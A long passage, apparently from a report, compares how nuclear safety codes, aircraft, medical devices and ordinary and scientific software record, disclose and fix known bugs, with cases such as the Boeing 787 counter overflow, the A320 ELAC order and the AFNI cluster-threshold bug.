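These figures are rough. The table is correct only if the bars in Smith's chart follow the order of its legend, and the results by code do not match the overall shares. The rows for HotSpot and MACCS2 add up to more than 100%, probably because some contractors ran both versions. With only 11 contractors, one answer changes a figure by 9 percentage points.

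About eight of the 11 contractors used the 2004 version of MACCS2, which was further behind its current release than any other version the Board's staff compared. For EPIcode, most contractors seem to have moved to a newer version that DOE had not approved. The registry had not produced a common practice across the sites, although that was one of its purposes.

The contractors also disagreed about what the list meant. Some thought they had to use the codes, and some relied heavily on the belief that DOE had done all the quality assurance. Others did not know about the guidance that came with the codes. None raised a safety concern, but any who had never received an error notice would have had little reason to.

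### A reviewed old version or an unreviewed new one

An old version has advantages. DOE has reviewed it and written instructions for it, and analysts have had years to learn its weaknesses. If every site runs the same version, regulators can compare results more easily. A new version may contain new errors. It may also have features that change the result substantially, and DOE has given no advice on whether to use them. This is a particular problem with MACCS.

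The case for the new version is that its developer has fixed errors and may have improved the physics. In *Recommendations for Streamlining the Toolbox Qualification Process*, written for an EFCOG task team, Pope (2020) argued that a code used for safety work must reflect current science as well as meet quality assurance rules. Some reviews of new versions had taken up to a decade, so contractors often had to use outdated software or audit the developer themselves. Old programs can also be hard to run on modern computers, and their developers may no longer fully support them.

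Comparing the two versions does not always show which result is right. Suppose a building needs safety controls if the estimated dose exceeds 25 units. The approved version gives 22 and the new one gives 28. The developer may have fixed a non-conservative error, in which case the building needs the controls. But the new version may use a different weather model by default, or it may contain a new bug. The analyst could turn off the new weather model and rerun the case. If the result falls to 22, the weather model explains the difference, and the analyst has to decide whether that model suits the site. If the result stays at 28, the analyst still needs the developer's list of changes and perhaps an independent calculation.

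The Board's staff suggested doing something similar for all sites. DOE could keep its own set of test cases, run each new release on them and investigate any result that changed. In the meantime, it could read the developers' revision histories to see which known errors affected the approved versions. Reading the histories would have taken much less work than a five-year review, and it would have addressed the registry's worst weakness, which was that DOE froze versions without listing their known errors. Analysts can work safely with a frozen version if they know which errors it contains and how to avoid them. Without a list, users lost the developers' corrections and did not reliably learn what they fixed.

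Pope proposed approving developers instead of individual versions. Reviewers would examine a developer's quality assurance programme on site every three years, with a lighter check each year in between. During that period they would look only at what had changed in each new release and anything those changes affected. This would be much faster, but a good programme is only indirect evidence that a particular formula is right, so Pope also wanted reviewers to run general tests and each site to run at least one test of its own whose answer was known from another method.

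The Board's staff were open to periodic audits of developers, with a streamlined process for minor updates, but wanted DOE or its contractors to evaluate major updates. That division seems better, because a major release is more likely to contain new physics that an audit of the developer's procedures would not test.

### From approval to a list

In 2021 DOE asked EFCOG for ways to reform the registry. The following year EFCOG presented options that included having contractors evaluate the codes and abolishing the registry. DOE has since kept the registry but withdrawn most of its earlier promises about it.

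*Safety Software Quality Assurance*, an older version of the Department of Energy's registry page, was still online in April 2024 and described the toolbox codes as "accepted". Sites did not have to use them, but those that did could do a less extensive assessment because of the codes' "established pedigree". DOE would also review major new versions "as necessary".

On its 2026 page, the Department of Energy lists the same eight codes in the same versions, with approval years from 2004 to 2017. It now says that it evaluated them against the requirements in effect when it added them to the list. Inclusion is not endorsement, preapproval or qualification for a particular application, and users are responsible for making sure that the software suits their purpose and complies with the department's rules.

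Before 2022, DOE officials told the Board's staff that the registry did not relieve contractors of their own quality assurance duties. But a 2014 DOE standard described the codes as having "pre-approval", and under the 2005 guide analysts did not need to defend them. The new page removes this contradiction. It does not help a contractor whose existing safety analysis relied on the earlier assurance. It also lists no known errors, so a new user of MACCS2 could still miss the 2009 advisory.

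Responsibility now rests mainly with each site's own quality assurance programme, including for keeping the inventory that DOE's 2026 order requires. Berkeley Lab's inventory records each program's name, version, operating environment and responsible organisation. Those organisations must check their entries at least once a year and document problems, their potential impact and the corrective action. A laboratory that hears of an error in MACCS2 can use such a list to quickly find out who runs the affected version.

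The laboratory still has to learn of the error. Smith's plan included a central point for error notices within two years and new guidance on the codes within four, and it deferred the question of whether DOE needs a centralised system. The notification point is the more urgent of these measures now that DOE disclaims approval. Eleven contractors can each evaluate the same release, with some duplicated work, but a contractor that finds an error needs a dependable way to warn the other ten.

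## 2015 to 2025: aircraft and medical devices put into use with declared bugs

The Department of Energy approved versions of its analysis codes without keeping a list of their known errors. Aircraft regulators expect manufacturers to compile such a list before the software is approved. A manufacturer may put a flight computer into service with unfixed bugs if it has recorded them, worked out how each could affect the aircraft and shown that any effect on safety is acceptable. Medical device makers in the United States follow a similar process.

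### Open problem reports

Developers of airborne software generally follow DO-178C, a 2011 industry standard, and record faults in problem reports. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to handle reports of unresolved problems in *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022). That document and *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sort problems into the same four classes. Neither document is binding, and a company can propose another way to meet the underlying rules.

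A bug report is open if nobody has closed it by the time the regulator approves the product. Closing it requires a formal review that confirms the fix works, so a bug that engineers have corrected and retested still counts as open until that review. The number of open reports is therefore a poor measure of how many bugs remain in an aircraft's software.

| Class | Meaning | What the summary should explain |
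|---|---|---|
| Significant | Could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure, or affect compliance with operating rules | Why the safety effect is acceptable, and any limits on functions or operation |
| Functional | Has or could have an effect on a function | What reduces the safety effect to minor or none, and any limits on functions or operation |
| Process | The developer departed from its own procedures, with no possible effect on safety or function | The extent of the departure, and why it can't have such an effect |
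| Life cycle data | A document or other development record is deficient, but the procedures were followed | Why the deficiency can't affect safety or function |

If more than one class fits, the company should use the most serious. For every entry, it should also identify the affected part, describe the problem in terms readers can understand and state the conditions in which it occurs. It should include known links to other open problems, because bugs that are harmless separately may cause harm together.

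According to the FAA, a company should fix a bug classed as "significant" before approval only if it can't justify the bug's safety effect or reduce that effect enough by other means.

Several companies may classify the same bug. Suppose a supplier makes a cockpit display that sometimes goes blank for two seconds. This might be a functional problem on an aircraft with a second display showing the same information, but it could be significant on an aircraft without one. The supplier doesn't know which aircraft will use its display, so it should classify the bug as significant. An aircraft maker whose aircraft has a second display can then lower the classification and explain why.

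As under Part 21, the customer may have to make the final judgement, but here the bug keeps the most serious label until someone who knows more removes that label. A company must also check with any other company that controls a safeguard before counting on that safeguard.

The supplier sends its summary to the other companies the problem affects, and to the regulator if the regulator asks. A maker of separately approved equipment may leave out process and data problems that don't matter for installation. The guidance does not provide for publishing the summary or giving it to passengers. Airlines would learn of a bug if it led to an operating restriction, but the guidance does not require anyone to send them the full summary.

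### The Boeing 787's 248-day limit

Makers also find dangerous bugs after approval. The FAA's main tool for dealing with these is the airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, change or limit an aircraft. One directive (Federal Register, 2015) concerned the Boeing 787's generator control units, the computers that manage its electrical generators.

Boeing found in laboratory tests that a software counter in the 787's generator control units overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which put the unit into failsafe mode. The 787 has four main units, one for each engine-mounted generator. If all four had been switched on at the same time, they would enter failsafe mode at once, regardless of flight phase, and the aircraft would lose all alternating-current power. The FAA warned that the crew could then lose control of the aircraft.

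Having four units normally protects an aircraft against the failure of one, but not when all four run the same software and start counting at the same moment.

The FAA did not give the size of the counter or the unit of time it used, but simple arithmetic suggests both. Programs often store a whole number in 32 binary digits, one of which marks whether the number is negative. The largest number that fits is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If the counter goes up by one every hundredth of a second, it runs out of room after

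2³¹ ÷ (100 × 60 × 60 × 24) ≈ 248.55 days.

The next value often wraps round to a large negative number, which makes no sense as a length of time. This explanation is an inference, but the match with 248 days makes it a strong one.

Switching the power off resets the count, so the FAA ordered operators to do this at least every 120 days. Two such intervals come to 240 days, so an aircraft that missed one shutdown would still not reach the overflow if the next came on time. Each shutdown took about an hour of work and cost $85, and the order applied to 28 aircraft on the United States register.

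The order took effect on 1 May 2015, without the usual public comment beforehand. Operators had a week to shut down any aircraft they had not shut down in the previous 120 days. In theory this left a small gap, since the counter on an aircraft already on day 245 could have overflowed before the week was up. But few airliners are likely to stay powered for eight months, and Boeing had sent operators instructions in April.

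Boeing planned to provide new software later that year, according to Avionics Today's *Boeing 787 Power Issue to Receive Software Fix* (2015). On 22 December, it issued its first instructions for installing the software. But the FAA did not propose making the installation compulsory until August 2017, and the final order, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), gave operators 12 months from 20 November 2018 to complete it. An aircraft could legally fly with the bug for four and a half years after the FAA first acted on it, as long as the operator kept switching the aircraft's power off and on.

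This restriction was reasonable because the trigger was predictable. The software could not overflow in an aircraft that had been switched off within the past 120 days, so operators didn't need the fix urgently. Installing the fix in all six generator control units took five hours, and some aircraft first needed new programs for measuring fuel and for communication between systems, which could take another 16 hours.

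At Boeing's request, the FAA also allowed operators to install later approved versions of the software without asking for special permission. An order that names only one version can require operators to keep using that version after the maker has released an improved one.

### The A320 order of November 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from the crew. It was at 35,000 feet in smooth air and lost about 100 feet. Of the 124 people on board, 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the investigation record reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website. The crew diverted to Tampa.

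The aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) turn commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces, including the elevators on the tail, which raise and lower the nose. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French air accident investigators, BEA, the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened as control switched between two ELACs. JetBlue told the FAA that ELAC 2 was faulty, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*.

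On 28 November, Airbus told operators to act, and EASA and the FAA issued emergency orders. Operators had to replace or modify each affected ELAC before the aircraft's next flight, except that an aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. The affected computers ran software standard L104, and the remedy was to return to the previous standard, L103+.

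Airbus (2025) estimated that around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. By 1 December, three days after the order, fewer than 100 still needed the fix. According to the Greek news site Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*, about two thirds of the affected aircraft needed only a return to the older software, which took around two hours. Hundreds more might have needed new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that the order covered 2,007 aircraft in the United States, of which about 550 were in a configuration that might need work. The FAA allowed three hours of labour for each.

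Airbus linked the problem to intense solar radiation, which it said could corrupt data that the flight controls need. A fast particle striking a computer's memory can change a stored one to a zero or a zero to a one, which engineers call a single event upset. Software can guard against this, for example by keeping three copies of an important value and using the value that at least two of them share. Without such a check, a single changed digit might cause a wrong command to the elevators.

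The Sun may not have been responsible, however. Single event upsets are more closely linked to bursts of high-energy protons than to flares, and there was no such burst in late October, according to *Single event upset*, by the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC. Most specialists therefore thought a cosmic ray was the more likely cause. This affects the remedy, because airlines could have kept flying and watched the space-weather forecast if only solar storms were dangerous, but no forecast can warn them of a single cosmic ray.

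Investigators had not proved that radiation of either kind caused the dive. In its preliminary assessment, reproduced in NTSB Reports, Airbus identified "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor. In July 2026, EASA replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which still called the ELAC malfunction only a possible contributing factor. A sudden dive does not by itself point to radiation. After a Qantas Airbus A330 dived over the Indian Ocean in 2008, injuring more than 100 passengers, Australian investigators considered a single event upset extremely unlikely, the SIDC notes.

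It is also unclear what was wrong with L104. An article in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's SCSC Newsletter (2026) suggests that L104 had added a function whose results no other channel cross-checked, and that the software did too little to protect important data, but presents this as a guess. Thales, which makes the ELAC, said that its computer met Airbus's specifications and that this software was not its responsibility.

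A contributor to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, was struck that the developers seemed to have got the system right and then got it wrong when they developed it further. DOE's contractors faced the same risk when they replaced an approved code with a newer release. On the A320, the older version was safer, at least for this fault.

EASA and the FAA were right not to wait for proof. They believed an uncommanded elevator movement could, in the worst case, overload the aircraft's structure. Nobody could predict when it would happen, and no precaution like the 787's regular shutdown could prevent it. Airlines also had an earlier version of the software that had been in service for years, and most could reinstall it in a few hours. If reinstalling it had taken months, grounding 6,000 aircraft over a possible cause would have been a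 much harder decision.

The July 2026 order kept the ban on L104 but let operators use later, unaffected ELAC versions that Airbus had approved. It also gave operators seven days from 22 July to update the flight manuals of the aircraft concerned.

### What medical device makers declare

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, asks manufacturers for a list of "unresolved anomalies". An anomaly is broadly any behaviour that departs from what the design or the user would lead one to expect. In *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), the FDA recommends including the list in an application to sell a device, whether the software is low or high risk. For each anomaly the maker should give:

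- a description, how it found the problem and, where possible, the cause;
- the effect on the device's safety and effectiveness, including how people use it;
- the reason, based on risk, for leaving the problem uncorrected.

The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it can expect questions. FDA staff receive the list in the application, whereas an aviation regulator may have to ask for the summary of open problems. But the FDA has no equivalent of the four aviation classes, so two manufacturers may describe similar bugs quite differently.

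Many devices also contain software that someone else wrote, such as an operating system or a database. The international standard for medical device software, IEC 62304, calls this "software of unknown provenance". If its failure could contribute to a hazard, the device maker must at least check the supplier's published list of anomalies for the version it uses and work out whether any could lead to harm. The requirement applies to the standard's two higher safety classes, where a failure could injure someone.

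The device maker's check depends on the quality of the supplier's bug list, and if the supplier publishes no list, there is nothing to check. The developer of a general-purpose database has probably never considered what a wrong value would do in a drug pump, so the device maker has to work out the consequences itself, as a nuclear plant does when it uses commercial engineering software.

Once a device is on sale, 21 CFR Part 806 covers corrections and removals. A correction includes repairing or modifying a device without moving it elsewhere, so a software update can count as one. A manufacturer that makes a correction to reduce a risk to health must report it to the FDA within 10 working days of starting the work. If the manufacturer decides that no report is necessary, it must keep a record of the correction and its reasons for not reporting it.

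The 10 days run from the start of the correction, so a company that has found a bug but is still deciding what to do about it has no deadline under Part 806. A separate rule requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 calendar days of learning of them. A bug that has already hurt someone should therefore be reported fairly soon, but the manufacturer may have more time to consider one that has appeared only in its own tests.

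### The phone app that drained insulin pumps

Tandem Diabetes Care's t:connect iPhone app let people monitor and control their insulin pump. In 2024, a bug in version 2.7 could make the app crash, after which the phone automatically restarted it. Each restart led to more Bluetooth communication with the pump, and repeated restarts could drain the battery of a pump that otherwise worked as intended. The pump might then shut down earlier than its user expected. Without insulin, blood sugar rises, which can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition.

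On 26 March 2024 Tandem told customers to install version 2.7.1. If the correction began that day, Tandem's report to the FDA was due by 9 April. The FDA announced the recall on 8 May and put it in Class I, its most serious category. The recall covered 85,863 devices. By mid-April the FDA had received reports of 224 injuries, about one for every 380 devices, and no deaths. Injury reports can miss cases and don't always establish the cause.

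An app that sometimes crashes and restarts can drain the pump's battery, which may run out while the user is asleep. A manufacturer could easily underrate this kind of bug, because the crashes sound like a nuisance and the pump can deliver insulin without the app. Pump manufacturers should judge a bug as the aviation guidance recommends, by its effect on the whole product as well as on the part that contains it.

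The pump update was much easier to deliver than the A320's, because users could download it at home. But a patient can miss the message or put off the update and keep using the pump, while an airline must carry out an order like EASA's before flying the aircraft.

### Who judges a bug, and who gets to see it

| Situation | Who judges the severity | Who is told | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
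| Aircraft bug open at approval | Equipment, system and aircraft makers | Affected companies, and the regulator on request | Usually nothing |
| Unsafe condition in an aircraft already in service | The maker, then the regulator | Owners and operators | The regulator's order |
| Medical anomaly open at application | The device maker, with FDA review | The FDA | Usually not the list |
| Medical correction to reduce a health risk | The device maker, then the FDA | The FDA and affected customers | The FDA's recall information |

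In both industries, the company that made the mistake is the first to judge how serious it is. The company knows the product best but has a reason to choose a lower severity class, since a serious bug could delay approval. The regulator's review is a partial check. An FDA reviewer who sees an inadequate explanation can ask for a better one before the device goes on sale. An aviation official can do the same, but only if they know the explanation exists.

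Publishing the lists might reveal how a product works or help someone attack it, and a long list of trivial faults could frighten patients away from a device that would help them. These arguments are weaker for a bug that users could avoid if they knew about it. Outsiders such as Lochbaum have used nuclear operators' error reports to question the regulator's decisions. A hospital engineer has no comparable list for an infusion pump, and may learn of an unfixed bug only if the maker mentions it in the instructions or later decides to correct it.

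## 2015 to 2026: how ordinary and scientific software handles known bugs

Makers of aircraft and medical devices list their unfixed bugs for regulators and other companies, but the public rarely sees the lists. For most other software, many developers publish the bug reports they receive, but they usually have no duty to warn users, fix the bug or revisit old results. Security flaws are the main exception, and since September 2026 European law has set deadlines for reporting some of them.

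### How developers record bugs

An issue tracker is a database of bug reports and requests, which many projects open to anyone on the web. A user describes a problem, the developers discuss it, and the entry stays open until someone closes it. Users can search the tracker before relying on a program, but a large project may have thousands of open entries, and developers sometimes close one because nobody has replied for months, even though the bug remains. Someone who ran the program last year and has no reason to check the tracker also won't learn about a bug from it.

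Release notes list what changed in each new version. AFNI, a free package of brain-imaging programs from the US National Institute of Mental Health, has a public change log in which each entry gives the date, the developer, the program, the type of change and a grade such as "micro" or "major". An entry from 18 May 2026 records a small fix to how the program 3dCM names its output files, and credits the person who noticed the problem. Researchers can use a log like this to check whether a program has changed since their analysis, but they usually have to work out for themselves whether the change affects their results.

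Many projects use three-part version numbers. The last part goes up for a bug fix, the middle one for a new feature, and the first for a change that could break other programs. Under this convention, a correction that alters every result a program produces may count as the smallest kind of release. The number is also useless to the reader of a paper that omits it.

### Withdrawing a faulty version

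Developers who want people to stop using a feature or version often deprecate it first, which means they announce that they plan to remove it. The program still works, which gives users time to change their own software. It may print a warning, but a warning is easy to miss in the output of an automated job.

A faster method is to "yank" a release. On PyPI, the main public collection of packages for the Python programming language, installation tools skip a yanked release unless a user asks for exactly that version. PyPI allows yanking because deleting a release can break every program that depends on it. In March 2016 a developer deleted left-pad, an 11-line program, from a similar collection for JavaScript, and thousands of projects could no longer be built.

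The exception for exact versions creates a problem for scientists, because good practice is to record the exact version of every package so that others can repeat the analysis. Anyone who installs from that record will get the yanked release, perhaps with a warning. Someone checking an old result needs that release, but it is a poor basis for new work. Yanking also doesn't affect copies that people have already installed.

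Finally, a developer can announce an end-of-support date, after which there will be no more fixes. Support for Python 2 ended on 1 January 2020, but programs written in it kept running. NQA-1 requires an organisation that retires a program to prevent its routine use. The developer of a free package can't do this, because the developer doesn't control users' computers and often doesn't know who the users are.

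### Licences that promise nothing

Most free software comes with a licence that supplies it "as is". The widely used MIT licence, for example, disclaims any liability for damage and every warranty, including any warranty that the software is fit for a particular purpose. Commercial licences often limit the maker's liability to the price the customer paid.

The licence on a volunteer's free program leaves the user with all the risk of a bug, including one the developer already knew about. It would be hard to ask more of the volunteer, who may never learn that an engineer has used the program to check a bridge. Customers who need warnings about bugs can sometimes pay for them, as nuclear plants do with the structural software company CSI. The law can also override a disclaimer, particularly when a product injures a consumer.

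### Why security flaws get different treatment

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a bug that an attacker could use to steal data, take control of a computer or stop it working. Announcing it before there is a fix helps attackers as well as users. Researchers and software makers therefore developed coordinated disclosure, which usually runs as follows:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker.
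2. The maker confirms it, works out which versions have it and prepares a fix.
3. The two agree on a date for making it public.
4. On that date the maker releases the fix with a security advisory, which identifies the affected versions and explains what users should do.

If a software maker does nothing about a reported flaw, the person who found it may publish it anyway. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The deadline pressures makers that would rather keep quiet, but it can also expose users if a fix takes longer.

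Most advisories carry a number from a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The catalogue identifies affected products and versions in a standard form, so an organisation can automatically compare it with a list of its own software. A site with an inventory like Berkeley Lab's could find a vulnerable program this way within minutes.

A formula that gives the wrong answer doesn't normally qualify for a CVE number, so a scan for CVE numbers will miss it. But such a bug is easier to disclose than a security flaw. No attacker is waiting to exploit it, so the developer has little reason to delay the warning until a fix is ready.

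### European reporting duties since September 2026

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates products with digital elements, which include software and connected hardware. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report certain security events took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the website for filing these reports the same day, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

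The duty covers actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the security of the product. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a malicious actor is known to be using.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware |
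| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month after the fuller notification |

The maker files each report with a national computer security response team, which passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. ENISA normally receives a copy at once. In exceptional circumstances the national team may delay passing the information on. The maker must also tell affected users and, where appropriate, all users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*.

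These limits are much shorter than the 60 days a nuclear supplier has to evaluate a deviation under Part 21. However, a maker is "aware" only once it is reasonably certain that the event has occurred, according to Commission guidance described in Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*. It may make an initial assessment before then, but must do so as soon as possible. The guidance, published on 27 July 2026, is not binding, but Jones Day expects enforcement authorities to use it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

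The duty applies to products that were on sale before September 2026. It also continues after the maker stops supporting a product, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out. But makers do not have to search their old products for flaws.

The Act's reporting rules largely exclude errors that only make a program give wrong answers. Even a serious security flaw need not be reported unless there is evidence that someone has exploited it. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could let malicious code run. This test concerns whether the product protects data, and a program with a faulty formula can do that while miscalculating a temperature. If the reactor programs SATAN or LOCBART were sold in Europe with a known coding error, the error alone would not have to be reported.

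Much scientific software also falls outside the Act for other reasons. The Act does not cover free and open-source software that nobody makes money from, or software used only remotely through a browser, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. Medical devices, motor vehicles and aviation products are also exempt. Organisations that support open-source projects as "stewards" will have limited reporting duties from 11 December 2027.

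### What the product liability rules add

A second European law, Directive 2024/2853, does cover wrong answers, but only after they have caused harm. It treats software as a product, including software that runs as a cloud service. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. A maker cannot use an "as is" clause to escape this liability.

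EU member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. In September, Baird (2026) counted three that had done so and twelve more with draft legislation. Germany's new rules cover apps and other software from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December, a date the EU recently corrected, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Older products remain under the previous rules.

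The directive also makes it harder for a maker to avoid liability for a known bug it leaves unfixed. Under the old law, a maker could argue that the defect arose after the product left its hands. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), that defence no longer works if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update within the maker's control. Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence, which could presumably include its bug tracker, and may presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses.

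The directive does not require the maker to tell anyone about a bug before it hurts someone. Only individuals can claim, and only for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or loss of data that they did not use professionally. A user who falls ill because an app miscalculated an insulin dose may have a claim. A company that pays for an unnecessary safety system because a program overestimated a hazard has no claim under the directive, and neither does a scientist who publishes a false result. Free software developed outside a commercial activity is again excluded, though a company that builds it into a commercial product may be liable.

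In Britain, the Law Commission proposed similar treatment for software in October 2026, but its consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the government has not changed the law.

### Fifteen years of wrong thresholds in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes related to blood flow at many thousands of points in the brain. With so many measurements, some points will look active by chance. Researchers therefore often report only clusters of neighbouring active points that are so large they are unlikely to have arisen by chance. One of AFNI's programs, 3dClustSim, calculates how large a cluster has to be to meet this standard.

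The program simulates a scan by filling an image of the brain with random noise, blurring the noise to resemble a real scan and rescaling it to a standard strength. It then finds the clusters that have formed by chance. After many repetitions, it can set a minimum cluster size that a false cluster should reach in only 5% of analyses.

The program mishandled the edges. Blurring weakened the noise there, so the simulation produced too few clusters near the edges, as if it were searching a smaller brain. The weaker noise at the edges also made the program underestimate the overall noise strength and scale the noise up too much, which should have made clusters bigger. The first effect was evidently stronger, since the program set its minimum cluster sizes too low. This made researchers using it more likely to report brain activity that was not there.

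Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, found the bug while testing the three most common fMRI packages. They took scans of 396 healthy people at rest, drew groups at random and looked for activity or for differences between groups. They should have found neither, so any significant result was a false positive. AFNI's false positive rates were often especially high, so the researchers examined its 3dClustSim program and found a 15-year-old error. They could do this only because AFNI's source code was public. AFNI's developers fixed the bug in May 2015, while the researchers were preparing their paper. In one example, the corrected program required clusters to be 15% larger.

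The effect on false positives was smaller than many news reports implied. The table uses two examples from the same researchers' *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* (2017). The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Threshold for calling a point active | False positives before the fix | After the fix | Intended rate | Share of the excess removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *p* = 0.01 (lenient) | 31.0% | 27.1% | 5% | 15% |
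| *p* = 0.001 (strict) | 11.5% | 8.6% | 5% | 45% |

Cox, Chen and colleagues, the package's developers, objected in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (2017) that critics had greatly overstated the bug's effect. Eklund's team agreed that the effect was minor. This is fair for the lenient threshold, where most of the excess false positives remained after the fix, but in the strict example the bug caused nearly half of them.

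The rest of the excess came from a statistical modelling error rather than a coding error. AFNI and the other two packages all assumed that the similarity between neighbouring points falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so large clusters appear by chance more often than the programs predicted.

### How many brain studies the bug affected

Public discussion confused the two problems. In 2016 the three researchers wrote in a journal article that their results cast doubt on the validity of "some 40,000 fMRI studies", roughly the whole fMRI literature. Nichols soon regretted the number. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), he estimated that about 15,000 papers had used corrected cluster statistics of some kind, and that about 3,500 of those had used a threshold of 0.01 or a more lenient one.

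Even these figures cover the wider statistical problem, not just the bug in 3dClustSim. Of the 480 studies in Nichols's sample, 57 used AFNI. If the same share holds for all 15,000 papers, about 1,800 used AFNI, and some of those may not have used 3dClustSim. The bug therefore probably affected fewer than a twentieth of the 40,000 studies in the original claim.

The journal at first refused to correct the sentence because it considered the error one of interpretation, not fact. It then agreed, and *Correction for Eklund et al., Cluster failure* (2016) withdrew the figure of 40,000. Within weeks, the journal had formally corrected the paper that exposed the bug, but authors who had used the faulty program had no general duty to check their own papers.

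Few of those papers could easily be checked. The researchers thought it unlikely that problematic analyses could be redone, because the field had archived and shared so little data. In their view, the only way to judge an old result was to reanalyse the original scans or apply a new threshold to a stored map of the whole brain, but most papers had published only pictures or tables of the strongest points. By contrast, the reactor-cooling rule requires every owner to estimate how an error affects its own result, and each owner has the inputs to do so.

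Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada (2016), in *Which Findings from the Functional Neuroimaging Literature Can We Trust?*, reanalysed the task studies from the 2016 article to estimate what proportion of the reported clusters were likely to be false. By that measure, most of the clusters originally reported as significant were trustworthy. Eklund's team replied that this could not be assumed to hold for other studies, which had used different software, scanner settings and numbers of people. Strong effects would probably survive either problem, but results that had only just reached significance might not.

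AFNI's developers repaired 3dClustSim instead of retiring it. They also added an option that drops the bell-curve assumption. *Progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in Alzheimer's disease* used this option because AFNI's developers recommend it.

### A chemistry script that depended on the computer

In 2014 Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published a procedure, with Python scripts, for working out the structure of a molecule. Chemists calculate the nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) signals that each candidate structure should produce, then see which candidate best matches the measured signals.

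A flexible molecule takes several shapes, called conformers, and each gives a slightly different signal. The calculated signal is an average weighted by how common each shape is:

δ = *p*₁δ₁ + *p*₂δ₂ + *p*₃δ₃ + …

Here δ₁ is the signal from the first shape and *p*₁ is the fraction of molecules in that shape, which depends on the shape's energy. The scripts read the energies and signals from separate files. To match them up, the scripts relied on the operating system to list both sets of files in the same order, but some systems do not sort files by name.

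Suppose 90% of the molecules have a shape with a signal of 7.0 parts per million (ppm), and 10% have one with a signal of 8.0. The correct average is 7.1. If the script swaps the energies, it calculates 7.9. The size of the error depends on how different the signals are and which files the script mismatches, so nobody can correct an old result by adding a fixed amount.

Philip Williams's group at the University of Hawai'i at Mānoa noticed the problem while identifying compounds from a cyanobacterium. *Characterization of Leptazolines A-D, Polar Oxazolines from the Cyanobacterium Leptolyngbya sp* (Neupane, Neupane and colleagues, 2019) reported that the calculated signals changed when the group ran the same scripts on a different computer. Windows 10 gave the right answer. Ubuntu 16 and one of the two macOS versions they tried gave wrong ones, according to ChemistryViews. The errors in their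 case were below 1 ppm, but Chemistry World noted that they could be much larger for other molecules.

By then more than 150 papers had cited the 2014 procedure. That is an upper estimate of the number affected by direct use, since some authors will have cited it without running the scripts, and others will have run them on a computer that sorted the files correctly. Readers usually can't tell which papers were affected, because chemists seldom state their operating system, and the exact version of the scripts isn't enough to show whether the files were sorted correctly.

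Williams's group released scripts that sort the files and warn the user of possible problems. They alerted the original developers, who planned to correct the 2014 article, and asked other chemists to recheck their results, though each author had to decide whether to do so. The original scripts now have a bug warning in a public registry of research tools, under the RRID entry *Willoughby–Hoye Python Scripts A-D*. The warning should help new users who look there, but someone who downloaded the scripts in 2015 would have to learn of the bug another way.

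### The Post Office's known-error log

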